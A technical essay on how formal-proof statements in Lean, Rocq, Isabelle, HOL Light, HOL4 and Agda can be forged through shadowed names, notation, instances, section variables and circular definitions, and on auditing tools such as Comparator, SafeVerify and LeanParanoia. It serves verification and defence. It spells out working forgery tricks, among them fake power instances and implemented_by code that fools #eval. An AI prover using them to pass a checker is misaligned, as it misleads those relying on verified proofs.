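Before the section's `End` line, `Check` prints `2 = 3`, and `Print Assumptions` lists the section variable `h`. After it, `Check` prints `2 = 3 -> 2 = 3`, and `Print Assumptions` lists nothing, because the variable has become an argument. A reader who runs only `Check` before `End`, or only `Print Assumptions` after it, can therefore miss the assumption. `Let False := True` in a section defines a fake `False` that disappears when the section closes, but the printed theorem then shows `True`.

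Lee's trick with the power instance does not carry over directly to Rocq's standard library, because `+` and `^` on natural numbers are notations for particular functions and involve no type class. A new notation does the same job:

```coq
Definition pow (a n : nat) : nat := 1.
Notation "x ^ n" := (pow x n) : nat_scope.

Theorem fermat (x y z n : nat) :
  0 < x -> 0 < y -> 2 < n -> x ^ n + y ^ n <> z ^ n.
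Proof. intros; discriminate. Qed.
```

If the file has already loaded the ordinary power notation, Rocq accepts the new notation but warns that it overrides the old one. The theorem amounts to 2 ≠ 1.

Some Rocq libraries use type classes for their operators, and there a new instance can change what a symbol means, as it can in Lean. Rocq's *Typeclasses* describes type classes as types whose values Rocq infers from the instances that users declare. Grosso (2021) was surprised when `Check` filled in an instance he had not asked for, and a debugging option showed him that Rocq had taken the first one it found. The type-class part of *package rocq-runtime* explains that Rocq keeps a setting for each class that determines whether it may assume that instances are unique, but the assumption alone does not rule out a second instance.

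### Constants and locales in Isabelle

Isabelle calls its files theories and puts the theory's name in front of each constant. The usual `False` is `HOL.False`, so a new theory can have its own:

```isabelle
theory Scratch imports Main begin

definition False :: bool where "False = True"

theorem contradiction: False
  by (simp add: False_def)

end
```

Isabelle should print the theorem as `False` and refer to the original constant as `HOL.False`, much as Rocq does. It rejects a second constant of the same name in the same theory. The command `hide_const` hides a constant's name without deleting the constant. If an imported theory contains another constant with the same short name, hiding the familiar one can make the short name refer to the other. Isabelle prints a fully hidden constant with two question marks, but these don't appear in a theorem that mentions only the substitute.

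Isabelle's counterpart to a section is a locale, which fixes parameters and states assumptions about them:

```isabelle
locale circle =
  fixes pi :: real
  assumes three: "pi = 3"
begin

theorem pi_rational: "pi ∈ ℚ"
  using three by simp

end
```

Inside the locale, the theorem reads "π is rational", but outside it becomes `circle ?pi ⟹ ?pi ∈ ℚ`. This form shows the assumption only as the word `circle`, so a reader has to look up what it requires, whereas Lean and Rocq print `π = 3` itself.

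### One instance per type and class

Isabelle's type classes are stricter than Lean's because a type constructor, such as `nat` or `list`, can have at most one instance of each class. Once the library has registered multiplication for the natural numbers, nobody can register another. The library also defines powers by repeated multiplication for every type with a one and a multiplication, so there is no separate power operation to replace. Lee's trick, as he wrote it, therefore fails in Isabelle.

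The symbol itself has no such protection. On the Isabelle mailing list in January 2012, Schmalz observed that nothing prevents users from configuring the parser to read "False" as "True". The same goes for powers:

```isabelle
definition pow :: "nat ⇒ nat ⇒ nat" where "pow a n = 1"

no_notation power (infixr "^" 80)
notation pow (infixr "^" 80)
```

The second command removes the `^` notation from the library's power function, and the third assigns it to the fake one. Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers then again means that 1 + 1 ≠ 1. This takes one more line than in Lean, which is little protection, although `no_notation` next to a familiar symbol is at least easy to notice.

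Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, replied to Schmalz that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen projects go wrong for other reasons, such as a model that didn't match reality, a wrong axiom or a proof of something irrelevant. Mark Adams, who wrote the prover HOL Zero, accepted that users had bigger worries but didn't think this was a reason to ignore the smaller ones. He expected that companies would one day outsource proofs to contractors, and that some contractors would cheat. Makarius Wenzel, another Isabelle developer, answered that developers could easily fix some of the weaknesses on Adams's list in Isabelle if they mattered in practice, but that there were more important things to do. That was a fair judgement about a community of colleagues, but it looks weaker for files from strangers or AI systems.

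In a later discussion with Makarius Wenzel, Tjark Weber wrote that Isabelle developed among users who normally don't cheat. He added that few people outside that community understand that an Isabelle theory is not itself a machine-checked proof.

Isabelle's nearest equivalent to an axiom report is `thm_oracles`, which lists the oracles a theorem depends on. Oracles are claims that Isabelle accepted from `sorry` or an external tool without a kernel proof. The fake `False` uses no oracles. A home-made version of this check once missed a real `sorry`. In an example that Kubota posted in 2017, a lemma uses `sorry` to claim that 1 + 1 = 3. A new type class then requires its members to satisfy that equation, and the lemma is used to make `nat` a member. When the equation was retrieved from the class as a theorem, the check no longer reported the `sorry`.

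### Constants that Isabelle defines later

Isabelle also lets a theory declare a constant with only a type and define it later, possibly with different meanings at different types (overloading). If a trusted statement uses a constant that its theory declares but never defines, whoever imports the theory can choose a definition that makes the statement easier to prove. Lean does not allow a declared constant to be defined later, so the same statement there would have to introduce the constant as an axiom or take it as an argument.

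Deferred definitions also let authors write circular ones. Steven Obua found in 2005 that Isabelle's checks could miss such circles. Suppose `c` applies both to lists and to pairs of a list and an element, with these definitions (`x # xs` is the list `xs` with `x` added at the front, `hd` gives a list's first element, and `tl` gives the rest):

- c (xs, x) = c (x # xs)
- c xs = ¬ c (tl xs, hd xs)

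For the list [5], the second line makes c [5] the negation of c ([], 5), and the first line makes c ([], 5) equal to c [5]. So c [5] equals its own negation, and any statement follows from that. Each definition looks harmless alone, and the first may come long before the second.

Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found a circular definition that passes through a type, which they describe in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Their example declares `c` as a truth value without defining it, defines a type T whose elements are True and `c`, and then defines `c` to mean that T has two different elements. If `c` is true, T contains only True, so it doesn't have two different elements and `c` is false. If `c` is false, T contains True and False, so `c` is true. Isabelle2014 accepted these definitions and allowed a proof of the genuine `HOL.False`.

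The repair makes Isabelle track more dependencies. A new constant or type depends on every constant and type constructor in its definition, and Isabelle rejects circular dependencies like the one in the example, where `c` depends on T and T depends on `c`. On his web page for the patch, Kunčar includes the proof of `False` as a theory file and notes that the patched Isabelle no longer accepts it. Popescu later explained that the paper proves that deferred overloaded definitions and type definitions are consistent together as long as they pass these checks. He also mentioned that Isabelle 2016 requires authors to be more explicit about overloading.

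People disagreed about how much this mattered. Tobias Nipkow, whom Kubota quotes, said that the problem "endangers the very core of what we are doing" and complained that a solution with working code had been available for a year. Wenzel thought that no prover of this family had ever been completely correct. Nipkow seems right, because the flaw was in the logic itself. The repair does not affect the fake `False` in `Scratch`.

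### HOL Light and HOL4

HOL Light has no namespaces. It keeps all constants in one list and rejects a new constant whose name is already on it, although users can repeat an identical definition. They therefore cannot define another `F`, HOL Light's name for falsehood.

An author can still change which constant the letter refers to. HOL Light translates between typed names and constants with a table called the interface map. The library uses it for good reasons. For example, people write `<=>` between two statements, although the underlying constant is ordinary equality. The same command can do this:

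```ocaml
override_interface ("F", `T`);;
TRUTH;;
```

`TRUTH` is the library's theorem that `T`, meaning true, holds. HOL Light also applies the map in reverse when it prints a term, so the second line should now display `|- F`, although the author hasn't had to prove anything. To find the constant's stored name, a reader can type `dest_const (concl TRUTH)`, which returns `T`.

HOL Light has no axiom report for individual theorems. The function `axioms ()` lists the axioms of the whole session, normally three, and changing the interface map doesn't affect this list. An author's own code can do more damage than a changed interface map, because a HOL Light proof is an OCaml program. In the discussion that Schmalz started, Adams claimed that he could prove false in about five lines without leaving a trace in HOL Light's state.

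HOL4, a related system, does have theories, so `bool$F` and a new `F` in another theory can coexist. It also lets an author redefine a constant within the current theory. To keep this consistent, HOL4 renames the old constant to include the word "old" and treats theorems about it as out of date, so they don't silently become claims about the new constant. This helps people who are revising a definition, but the new constant still takes over the familiar name.

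### Renaming on import in Agda

Agda's standard library writes truth as `⊤` and falsehood as `⊥`. One import can swap them:

```agda
open import Data.Unit using (tt) renaming (⊤ to ⊥)

contradiction : ⊥
contradiction = tt
```

`tt` is the standard proof of `⊤`. The file defines no new proposition, so a search for suspicious definitions finds only the theorem. Like Lean's `open ... renaming`, this falls just outside the four conditions. In this file, Agda prints the theorem's type as `⊥`, since that is the name in scope. In a file that imports `⊤` under its normal name, it should print `⊤`.

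Operators in Agda are ordinary names with underscores where the arguments go, so an author can hide and redefine them like any other name. After `open import Data.Nat hiding (_^_)`, a file can define its own `_^_` that always returns 1. The `hiding` clause is necessary because Agda generally rejects a definition whose name is already in scope, whereas in Rocq the new definition would shadow the old one.

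Agda doesn't have an axiom report for each theorem. Its `--safe` option checks a whole file and rejects postulates (Agda's axioms) and options that could make the logic inconsistent. The redefined `⊥` passes because it uses neither.

| System | New constant with a familiar short name | Second constant with the same full name | Ways to change a familiar symbol | Report on assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
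| Lean 4 | Yes, in a namespace | Error | Instances, notation | `#print axioms`, per theorem |
| Rocq | Yes, in a new file or module | Error | Notation, and instances in some libraries | `Print Assumptions`, per theorem |
| Isabelle | Yes, in a new theory | Error | Notation, but no second instance | `thm_oracles`, per theorem, for oracles |
| HOL Light | No | Error, unless the definition is identical | Interface map | `axioms ()`, per session |
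| HOL4 | Yes, in a new theory | The old constant gets another name | Notation and overloading | A tag on each theorem |
| Agda | Yes, if the familiar name is not in scope | Error | Renaming, or a new definition | `--safe`, per file |

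## Inspecting a suspect statement without a trusted copy

Suppose a reader receives a Lean project from a stranger, its last theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and the reader has no formal statement to compare it with. The reader can still find most substitutions, but not with the checks Lean users run every day.

### Why the routine checks pass

The Lean Language Reference lists its checks from weakest to strictest, starting with the blue tick, which even the toy `Prime` theorem gets. Running `lake build` without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Both rule out an unfinished proof or a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but a theorem about the wrong square root still compiles.

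The next check is `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the proof depends on, including through other theorems. A `sorry` in a distant lemma therefore appears as `sorryAx`. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, the proof relies on the output of compiled code. Substituted definitions and instances add nothing to the list, so this check does not detect them.

The third check is a program called lean4checker, which Lean has included since version 4.28 under the name `leanchecker`. When Lean compiles a file, it stores the declarations and proofs in an `.olean` file. The checker reads them from there and runs the kernel on them again. This catches a theorem that some code in the project added to the environment without a kernel check, but it doesn't catch a substitution. Lee's file contains an instance that returns 1 and a correct proof about that instance, so both pass again. According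 to the manual, the check is meaningful only if nobody has used Lean's extensibility to change how Lean interprets the statement.

### Printing what the file leaves out

The cheapest inspection is to make a new file that imports the suspect one and opens no namespaces, and to run `#check` there. Lean prints a constant under a short name only if it would read that name back as the same constant. Inside `namespace hack`, `#check impossible` gives `sqrt 4 = 4`. In the new file, Lean should print this:

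```lean
impossible : hack.sqrt 4 = 4
```

The same command prints section variables as arguments. An `export` line in the suspect file can make Lean print the short name again, so it helps to add `set_option pp.fullNames true`, which makes Lean print full names. This option also exposes the renamed sine function, because Lean then prints `cos 0 = 0` as `Real.sin 0 = 0`.

Lee's power still appears as `x ^ n`, because an instance is a hidden argument. `set_option pp.explicit true` makes Lean print those arguments. If the author has called the instance `onePow`, each power now looks like this:

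```lean
@HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat onePow) x n
```

If the statement used Mathlib's ordinary power, `Monoid.Pow` would normally appear in place of `onePow`. A forger will choose a less conspicuous name than `onePow`, so the reader should run `#print` on the instance to check its definition.

After `notation "RiemannHypothesis" => True`, Lean normally applies the rule in reverse when it prints, so `True` appears as `RiemannHypothesis`. A third option, `set_option pp.notation false`, turns this off. `pp.all` combines all three settings but doesn't unfold definitions, so a forged `Nat.Prime` looks the same as the real one under every option. Running `#print Nat.Prime` shows its definition.

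Explicit output is hard to read. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), shows a one-line HOL Light formula about `<` and `<=` that takes six lines in fully explicit form. He argued that reading everything this way would slow an auditor down and cause other mistakes. Rute still wanted people to inspect important statements as kernel terms, even statements written by someone they trust. A sensible compromise is to read the ordinary version first and then expand the operators and names that matter.

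Printed output from a hostile file may also be misleading. A Lean file can register its own display functions, which stay active when another file imports it. Adams described a similar weakness in HOL Light, where a user can replace the printer with one that displays theorems wrongly.

Readers can also inspect instances with the trace that Lee suggested. The line `set_option trace.Meta.synthInstance true` makes Lean show its search for an instance, including the candidates it tried and the one it used. The reader has to put this line above the theorem in the source file and recompile the file, because a compiled theorem contains only the result of the search. The trace reveals new instances but none of the other substitutions. Lee wished for an easier method, since it can be difficult to find where an instance comes from.

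### Printing a formula and reading it back

The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk proposed a test of the text a proof assistant prints. He calls a system Pollack-consistent if, in Kubota's (2017) wording, it can correctly parse the formulas that it printed. When the system reads a printed formula back in, the result should be the original formula.

Adams gives an example where HOL Light fails. HOL Light writes "for all" as `!` and "there exists" as `?`, and it lets a program create a variable with almost any name. Adams created one whose name was the text `!y. y` and proved that some x equals it, which is trivial. HOL Light displayed the theorem like this:

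```ocaml
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

Anyone would read this as "some number equals every number". HOL Light would parse it the same way if someone typed it back in, so the text no longer represents the theorem it was printed from.

A shadowed `False` passes Wiedijk's test, which checks whether printed text parses back to the same statement. Inside `namespace Demo`, Lean prints the constant `Demo.False` as `False`. If you type `False` there, the elaborator looks in the enclosing namespace first and finds `Demo.False` again. The test passes because the printer and parser follow the same namespace, but `contradiction : False` still misleads anyone who takes `False` to mean the prelude's `False`.

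Adams therefore also asked that the printed text represent the formula correctly to a reader, which he called faithfulness. He pointed out that a printer that swapped "true" and "false" could be Pollack-consistent if the parser swapped them back, but it would not be faithful.

Kubota built this case in R0, his own small prover. He stored the formula for truth under the name `MYDEF`, and R0 displayed it as `T`. Then he removed the definitions of `T` and `F` and gave the name `F` to the formula previously named `T`. R0 now displayed the stored formula as `F`. R0 does not allow definitions to be removed by default, so Kubota had to switch on a special option. He thought full protection of printing and parsing against a malicious user was desirable, but probably possible only in less interactive systems such as R0 and HOL Zero.

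Lean could print statements more faithfully by always using full names, though they would be somewhat harder to read. This would expose `Demo.False` but not the forged `Nat.Prime`, which already has the expected full name.

### Listing the definitions that need reading

The most useful inspection is to list a statement's dependencies. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Collect the constants in the theorem's type, including hidden arguments.
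2. For each one, add the constants in its own type and, if it is a definition, in its body.
3. Repeat until no new constants turn up.
4. Remove every constant that comes from a trusted library.

The remaining definitions are those on Pollack's reading list that don't come from the library. A project with 10,000 lemmas may have only three of them to read. In the square root example, the only one is `hack.sqrt`. In Lee's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the power instance stays on the list no matter how far it is from the theorem.

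The last step should check the module each constant comes from, which Lean records, rather than its name. A forged `riemannZeta` has the right name but comes from `EvilStuff`, so it stays on the list, as does the version of `RiemannHypothesis` spelled with a Greek omicron. The reader should use their own copy of Mathlib for this check.

An empty list isn't a guarantee, because a renamed library function and the assumptions `π = 3` and `Fact False` add nothing to it. So the reader needs both the list and the printed type.

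| Inspection | Shadowed short name | Replaced library definition | Section variable | New instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling, `#print axioms`, `leanchecker` | No | No | No | No |
| `#check` in a new file | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| `#check` with full names | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `#check` with `pp.all` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing instance search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dependencies from outside the library | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

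How much reading this saves depends on the project. *Why Lean?* (2026), a programmer's personal notes, cites a claim from the Lean Atlas paper that 95 to 99 per cent of proofs need no human review if you trust Lean's type checking and Mathlib. The figure is lower for projects with many definitions. That sounds plausible, but having less to read doesn't necessarily make the review easier. A project that introduces a new branch of mathematics may leave hundreds of definitions to check, and a forger needs to tamper with only one of them.

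### Theorems that test a definition

Besides reading a definition, you can find out what it means by proving things about it. When Lee posted the fake power, Ruben Van de Velde suggested checking that 2 ^ 2 is 4 and not 1. Examples like this, often called sanity theorems, rule out the crudest fakes, but not one that returns 1 only for exponents above 2, a possibility Pechersky had already raised.

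Kevin Buzzard's proposal is much stronger. For Fermat's Last Theorem, he said, one could prove the defining facts about addition, powers, the ordering and the numeral 3, along with the basic axioms of the natural numbers. For powers, the defining facts are these two equations:

```lean
a ^ 0 = 1
a ^ (n + 1) = a ^ n * a
```

The first equation fixes every power with exponent 0, and the second fixes each later power from the one before, so only the real power function satisfies both. The fake power function that gets squares right fails at n = 2, where the second equation would make 1 equal to a³.

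The equations use other symbols, however, and those need testing too. Suppose the author also declares a multiplication that returns its first argument. Then `a ^ n * a` is the same as `a ^ n`, and Lee's constant power passes both tests. This is why Buzzard's list has to go all the way down to zero and successor. A shorter test is to compare the symbol with the library function:

```lean
theorem pow_ok (a n : Nat) : a ^ n = _root_.Nat.pow a n := rfl
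```

Daniel Weber objected that an author can get around all of these tests by redefining the power operation after proving things about it. If Lee's instance comes after `pow_ok`, that theorem remains true because its kernel term contains the earlier instance. `pow_ok` and the main theorem both display `a ^ n`, but the notation refers to a different operation in each. A `local instance` around the main theorem has the same effect even if `pow_ok` comes later in the file.

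Weber's objection holds for tests that the file's author supplies. It is weaker when a reader inserts `pow_ok` directly above the theorem, in the same section, and recompiles the file. The reader should still run `#check` on the test, because every sanity theorem is provable in a section with `[Fact False]` among its variables.

It is also risky to replace these proofs with a quick calculation. Lean's `#eval` command runs compiled code, and an author can attach different code to a definition:

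```lean
def goodPow (a n : Nat) : Nat := Nat.pow a n

@[implemented_by goodPow]
def badPow (a n : Nat) : Nat := 1

#eval badPow 2 3   -- should print 8
theorem two_cubed : badPow 2 3 = 1 := rfl
```

The kernel ignores `goodPow` and uses the definition that returns 1. Someone who tests a few values with `#eval` would see only correct answers.

More advanced concepts take more work to test well. For example, proving that a definition of the zeta function gives the correct value at 2 wouldn't show that it is right elsewhere. To test the whole definition, one could prove that the function equals the usual infinite series where that series converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. It may be easier to use Mathlib's definition instead.

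### Auditing the proof of the Kepler Conjecture

Adams wanted experts to do this kind of inspection routinely for major formal proofs. An auditor, he argued, should be independent of the project and should assume malice instead of relying on the improbability of an innocent mistake. His audit has three stages:

1. Run the original project and identify its final theorem.
2. Export the individual proof steps and replay them in a different, trusted system.
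3. In that system, examine the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and every definition it depends on.

The second stage removes the need to read the project's source files. The auditor uses the trusted system's own printer to inspect what that system contains at the end.

His test case was Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler Conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. It was a good candidate for suspicion. Hales had divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered cash for their proofs, and about ten people had proofs included. Their code could do anything as long as it added no axioms and proved the agreed statement under the agreed name.

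Adams audited only the main text, roughly 450,000 lines of code. Exporting the proof took about 7 hours. Replaying it took about 6 hours in HOL Zero and just over 30 minutes in a clean copy of HOL Light. Both systems showed the same final theorem, and HOL Zero's list of axioms had not grown.

He then started on the definitions. The formal conjecture is about a set V of points, the centres of spheres of radius 1. If V is a packing, there must be a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is no more than

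πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing by r³ gives the familiar density π/√18, about 74 per cent, plus an error that tends to zero as r grows. The definition of `packing` requires any two different points to be at least 2 apart, which is the correct condition for non-overlapping spheres of radius 1.

Most of the theorem's difficulty depends on that number. If a contributor had changed the 2 to a 3, the theorem would look the same, but a simple volume argument would prove it. Spheres of radius 1.5 around the centres would not overlap, so there could be only about 0.30r³ centres, far below the limit of about 0.74r³. Only the third stage would expose this change. Replaying the proof in another system would not, because the new system would receive the altered definition and a valid proof about it.

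Adams stopped after `packing` and listed the definitions that a full audit would cover next, including those of distance and the number of elements in a set. The theorem he examined also assumes results from other parts of Flyspeck, which he left out of his audit. He had worked on the project, so by his own standard the audit was not independent. It does show that the method is practical for a very large proof.

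He also printed an extract from Flyspeck in the paper, in which he had changed an exponent in a trigonometric lemma from 2 to 4, making it false. He challenged readers to work out how he had still proved it. The answer was a call to an innocently named function, `eval`, which was already in the project and could turn arbitrary data into a theorem. This trick uses a hole in HOL Light rather than a substituted name, and the export in stage two would have caught it. It is still a good argument against relying on people to spot tricks in source code, including an odd `instance` line.

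### LeanParanoia

The program *LeanParanoia* automates part of this search in Lean. The user gives it the name of a theorem, and it examines the theorem's dependencies, runs lean4checker and lists any failures. It doesn't need a trusted statement file. It checks for unfinished proofs, unusual axioms, unsafe code, native computation and tampering with the basic rules of data types. It also reports uses of `implemented_by`, which would expose the `badPow` trick.

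One of its checks targets changed meanings by searching the source text for forbidden phrases, which by default include `local instance` and `local notation`. Users can add phrases, or allow particular ones if a legitimate project needs them. A text search is easy to avoid. Neither of these phrases matches Lee's original line, which begins with a plain `instance`, or matches `namespace hack` and `def sqrt`. None of the program's other listed checks seems designed to detect that `sqrt` is also the name of a library function. A list of dependencies outside Mathlib is more reliable for finding shadowed names.

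The LeanParanoia project publishes a comparison of several proof verifiers on a collection of exploits. Oliver Dressler announced it in November 2025. He said he had compiled the test cases himself, some from an example by Eric Wieser, and warned that neither the tool nor the tests had really been tested. The comparison covers exploits that LeanParanoia detects, so it can help someone choose between tools but is a poor guide to what LeanParanoia misses.

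The program's documentation also warns that the tool is new and cannot guarantee complete soundness. For critical proofs, the documentation recommends a verifier such as Comparator or SafeVerify, which compares the submission with a trusted statement.

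## Checking a proof against a trusted statement

In May 2025, Rute posted two lines of Lean that made `+` on natural numbers mean multiplication and then proved that 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiled, lean4checker accepted it, the axiom report was clean, and `#check` printed `1 + 0 = 0`. He proposed that Lean's developers build a tool to compare a submitted theorem with a reference version written by someone else. They made such a tool, Comparator, public later that year.

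The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a separate file and puts `sorry` where the proof would go. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the whole trusted statement file (Comparator's documentation calls it the challenge) could be this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := sorry
```

The trusted file imports only Mathlib, so `^` and `<` have their usual meanings. The submitted file must contain a theorem with the same full name. Lean elaborates the two files separately, and the tool compares the resulting kernel terms, so it doesn't matter how similar the typed statements look. The terms must match, and so must the definitions of everything the statement depends on.

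Mario Carneiro, who develops the checker lean4lean, suggested something simpler in Rute's discussion. The trusted file would define `RiemannHypothesis` as a proposition, a later extension of the trusted file's environment would contain the proof, and the kernel would confirm that the proof has that type. This is much like the import arrangement Johan Commelin recommended for Lee's fake power. Carneiro thought comparing two unrelated environments would be difficult because Lean handles them poorly. Rute replied that people don't usually train AI models, or grade students, on theorems whose statement is a single name. Carneiro's method is logically sound, but it loads the suspect code, which may be hostile, into the same Lean process as the trusted statement.

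Rute also pointed out that Carneiro's own proof system, Metamath Zero, already separates the statement from the proof. A reader inspects a specification, and the verifier checks the proof against it.

### Comparator's procedure

The user lists the names of the theorems to check and the axioms to allow in a configuration file. According to Lean's documentation for Comparator, the tool then works through six steps:

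1. It builds the trusted file in a sandbox, where the build can read the whole file system but write almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
2. It runs a program called lean4export, also in a sandbox, to write out the compiled declarations in a format that other programs can read.
3. It builds and exports the submitted file in the same way.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the trusted statements is the same in the submitted environment.
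5. It checks that the submitted proofs use only the allowed axioms.
6. It replays the submitted environment through Lean's kernel.

Steps 5 and 6 address Pollack's question of whether the submission is a theorem. Step 4 reduces the question of which theorem it is to the question of what the trusted file means.

Lean can load its own compiled files directly, but the export step keeps Comparator from having to do so. In the October 2025 discussion that Rute opened, Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, explained that these files contain memory pointers that Lean follows without checking them. A malformed file could therefore interfere with the program that loads it. If only the exporter loads the file, an attacker can only send Comparator bad data. Böving said that precautions of this kind took up most of the running time. The checking logic itself took 176 lines of code.

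Step 4 ignores definitions that only the proof uses. A submission can define `hack.sqrt` and prove lemmas about it, as long as `hack.sqrt` does not affect the statement.

### The fake square root, zeta function and power

In the square root example, suppose the trusted file states `Real.sqrt 4 = 4`. The submitted theorem has the same name, `impossible`, and its author typed `sqrt 4 = 4`, but its kernel term contains `hack.sqrt`, so step 4 fails. Xin and colleagues ran this example through verify_proof, AXLE's own comparison tool, which rejected the theorem with a message listing `√4 = 4` as the expected statement and `hack.sqrt 4 = 4` as the submitted one.

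The fake zeta function gets past the comparison of theorem statements. The trusted file imports Mathlib and states `rh : RiemannHypothesis`. The submission states the same theorem but uses the forged `riemannZeta` that always equals 1. Both statements are the constant `RiemannHypothesis`, which has the same definition in both environments, so Comparator goes on to compare the constants inside that definition. It finds two different bodies for `riemannZeta` and rejects the submission. It rejects the forged `Nat.Prime` in the same way.

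The statement with Lee's power looks identical to the trusted one on the page, but its kernel term contains Lee's instance where the trusted term has Mathlib's, so step 4 fails. If a forger avoids importing the library's instance and gives a fake one the same full name, the statements match, but the two instances have different bodies.

The same comparison catches tricks that a list of new definitions would miss. A theorem in a section with `[Fact False]` has an extra argument that the trusted statement lacks. A renamed sine appears in the term as `Real.sin`. The kernel term doesn't contain notation, so if a submission turns the word `RiemannHypothesis` into a symbol for `True`, its theorem has the type `True`.

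### What Comparator assumes

The Lean Language Reference calls this method the gold standard and recommends it for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Comparator's guarantee rests on several assumptions, which its documentation lists:

- The user controls or trusts the build configuration and everything that the trusted file imports.
- The user hasn't already compiled the submission, or any other hostile file, on the same machine.
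- The sandbox works, and the submission can't escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct. If the user also turns on the independent checker nanoda, it is enough for one of the two to be correct.
- The user isn't running Comparator from a privileged account.

The second assumption puzzled Boris Alexeev, who works on AI proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started, Alexeev said that he often works on parts of a solution for a long time, so he has probably compiled it before he is ready to check it. The assumption exists because Lean code can change files, including the trusted file, while it compiles. Rute answered that the solver can compile the proof as often as they like, provided the trusted file is somewhere safe and the final check runs on a fresh machine.

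The kernel assumption has already failed once, with the bug that Ramana Kumar found in 2026.

Comparator's treatment of the prelude has changed since its first version. As of 22 October 2025, Lean's documentation said only that Comparator compared the declarations used in the trusted statement. When Joseph Myers asked about an adversarial prelude that week, Böving acknowledged a gap. A submission could alter a part of the prelude that the proof used but the statement didn't, without Comparator detecting the change. For example, it could pair a statement of pure logic, which doesn't mention natural numbers, with an altered `Nat` like the one in the test that nanoda once failed. Böving thought such an attack unlikely, since most statements would use the relevant parts of the prelude, and said that running a second checker would close the gap.

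The current version always compares the prelude declarations that the kernel treats specially, whether or not the statement uses them, so both files must now import the default prelude.

No version can detect a mistake in the trusted file. If its author forgets that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero and so writes the wrong statement, Comparator checks that the submission proves that wrong statement. The manual lists human error and misleading presentation in this file among the remaining issues.

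### SafeVerify and verify_proof

SafeVerify is older than Comparator and simpler to run. The user compiles the trusted file and the submission, then passes both compiled files to SafeVerify. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, it replays the declarations in both files through the kernel. It then checks that each declaration in the trusted file has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the trusted version depends on `sorry`. Submitted theorems can use only the three usual axioms.

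SafeVerify doesn't sandbox compilation, and it trusts whatever the files import. Carneiro noticed the trust in imports in May 2025. GasStationManager, SafeVerify's developer, answered that he had designed it for single files submitted through a website to a fixed Lean installation.

The fake zeta function would probably get past SafeVerify. The trusted file's only declaration of its own is the theorem `rh`, and the submission has a theorem with the same name and the same type, `RiemannHypothesis`. The documented rules don't require SafeVerify to look up Mathlib's definition, because it isn't in the trusted file. A judge can block the forgery by requiring every submission to import all of Mathlib, so that Lean reports a clash. The fake square root and the fake power don't need this precaution, since they change the theorem's type.

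AXLE's verify_proof also takes a trusted file and a submission. It rejects theorems that have the wrong type, contain `sorry`, use extra axioms or rely on code marked `unsafe`. According to its documentation, Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the tool replaces the submission's imports with a standard header by default, so a forged `riemannZeta` would fail to compile. The tool trusts Lean's environment and doesn't replay it through the kernel, so it does not defend against submissions that deliberately bypass Lean's normal checking. Its developers recommend a stricter tool for untrusted code.

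The tools differ partly because their developers wanted different things. In October 2025, Jannis Limperg told Böving that people training AI provers needed a fast checker, because expensive processors sit idle while it checks each batch of proofs. Böving didn't want to add a fast mode to Comparator because he wanted it to be the "ultimate judge" and thought nobody would know what a pass meant if it had several modes. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name. Limperg later co-wrote the AXLE paper.

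| | Comparator | SafeVerify | verify_proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions from imported files | Compared, if the statement depends on them | Trusted | Standard header by default |
| Comparison of statements | Exact terms | Exact terms | Allows unfolding by default |
| Kernel replay | Yes, including library code | Yes, without imports | No |
| Sandbox for the build | Yes | No | Yes |
| Median time in AXLE's test | 95.7 s | 10.1 s | 0.97 s |

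### AXLE's test on 1,000 requests

Xin and colleagues measured the times in the table by testing their own tool and its two competitors on 1,000 requests drawn at random from AXLE's production traffic. Each request contained a trusted statement and a candidate proof. All three tools ran on the same type of machine, with a limit of 600 seconds per request. Comparator took about 42 hours in total, SafeVerify about 10 and verify_proof about two and a half. Böving had earlier measured about 20 seconds for a single proof of an Erdős problem on one processor core, which he considered acceptable for a final check but not for AI training.

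Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests and gave the same verdict as verify_proof on the other 938. Both tools rejected 880 of those. Agreement on rejections isn't strong evidence that the tools are equally strict, because any reasonable checker rejects a file that doesn't compile or still contains `sorry`.

The informative cases are the 58 that verify_proof accepted, and Comparator accepted all of those too. With a sample this small, the true rate of wrongly accepted proofs could be as high as about 5 per cent. The requests also came from AXLE's ordinary users, who mostly had no reason to deceive it. The test therefore supports using verify_proof for everyday work, but it doesn't show how the tool performs against someone trying to cheat. Xin and colleagues found no submissions in this traffic that passed verify_proof and failed the stricter tools, but they acknowledge that people can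 construct them.

SafeVerify reached a verdict on 999 requests and agreed with verify_proof on 992. It rejected the other seven, which verify_proof and Comparator both accepted, because of how private names are stored. A private name includes the name of the file's module, so the same private helper has one stored name in the trusted file and another in the submission. SafeVerify looked for the name from the trusted file, didn't find it and reported a missing declaration.

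The 99.3 per cent agreement that Xin and colleagues report understates the problem. verify_proof accepted only 58 of the 999 requests, so SafeVerify rejected about one in eight of the proofs that passed the other two tools.

The seven submissions presumably used their private helpers only in proofs. If a private function appeared in the statement, the two statements should differ because the function has two stored names, and Comparator would also reject the submission under its documented rule.

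### Correct proofs that fail the comparison

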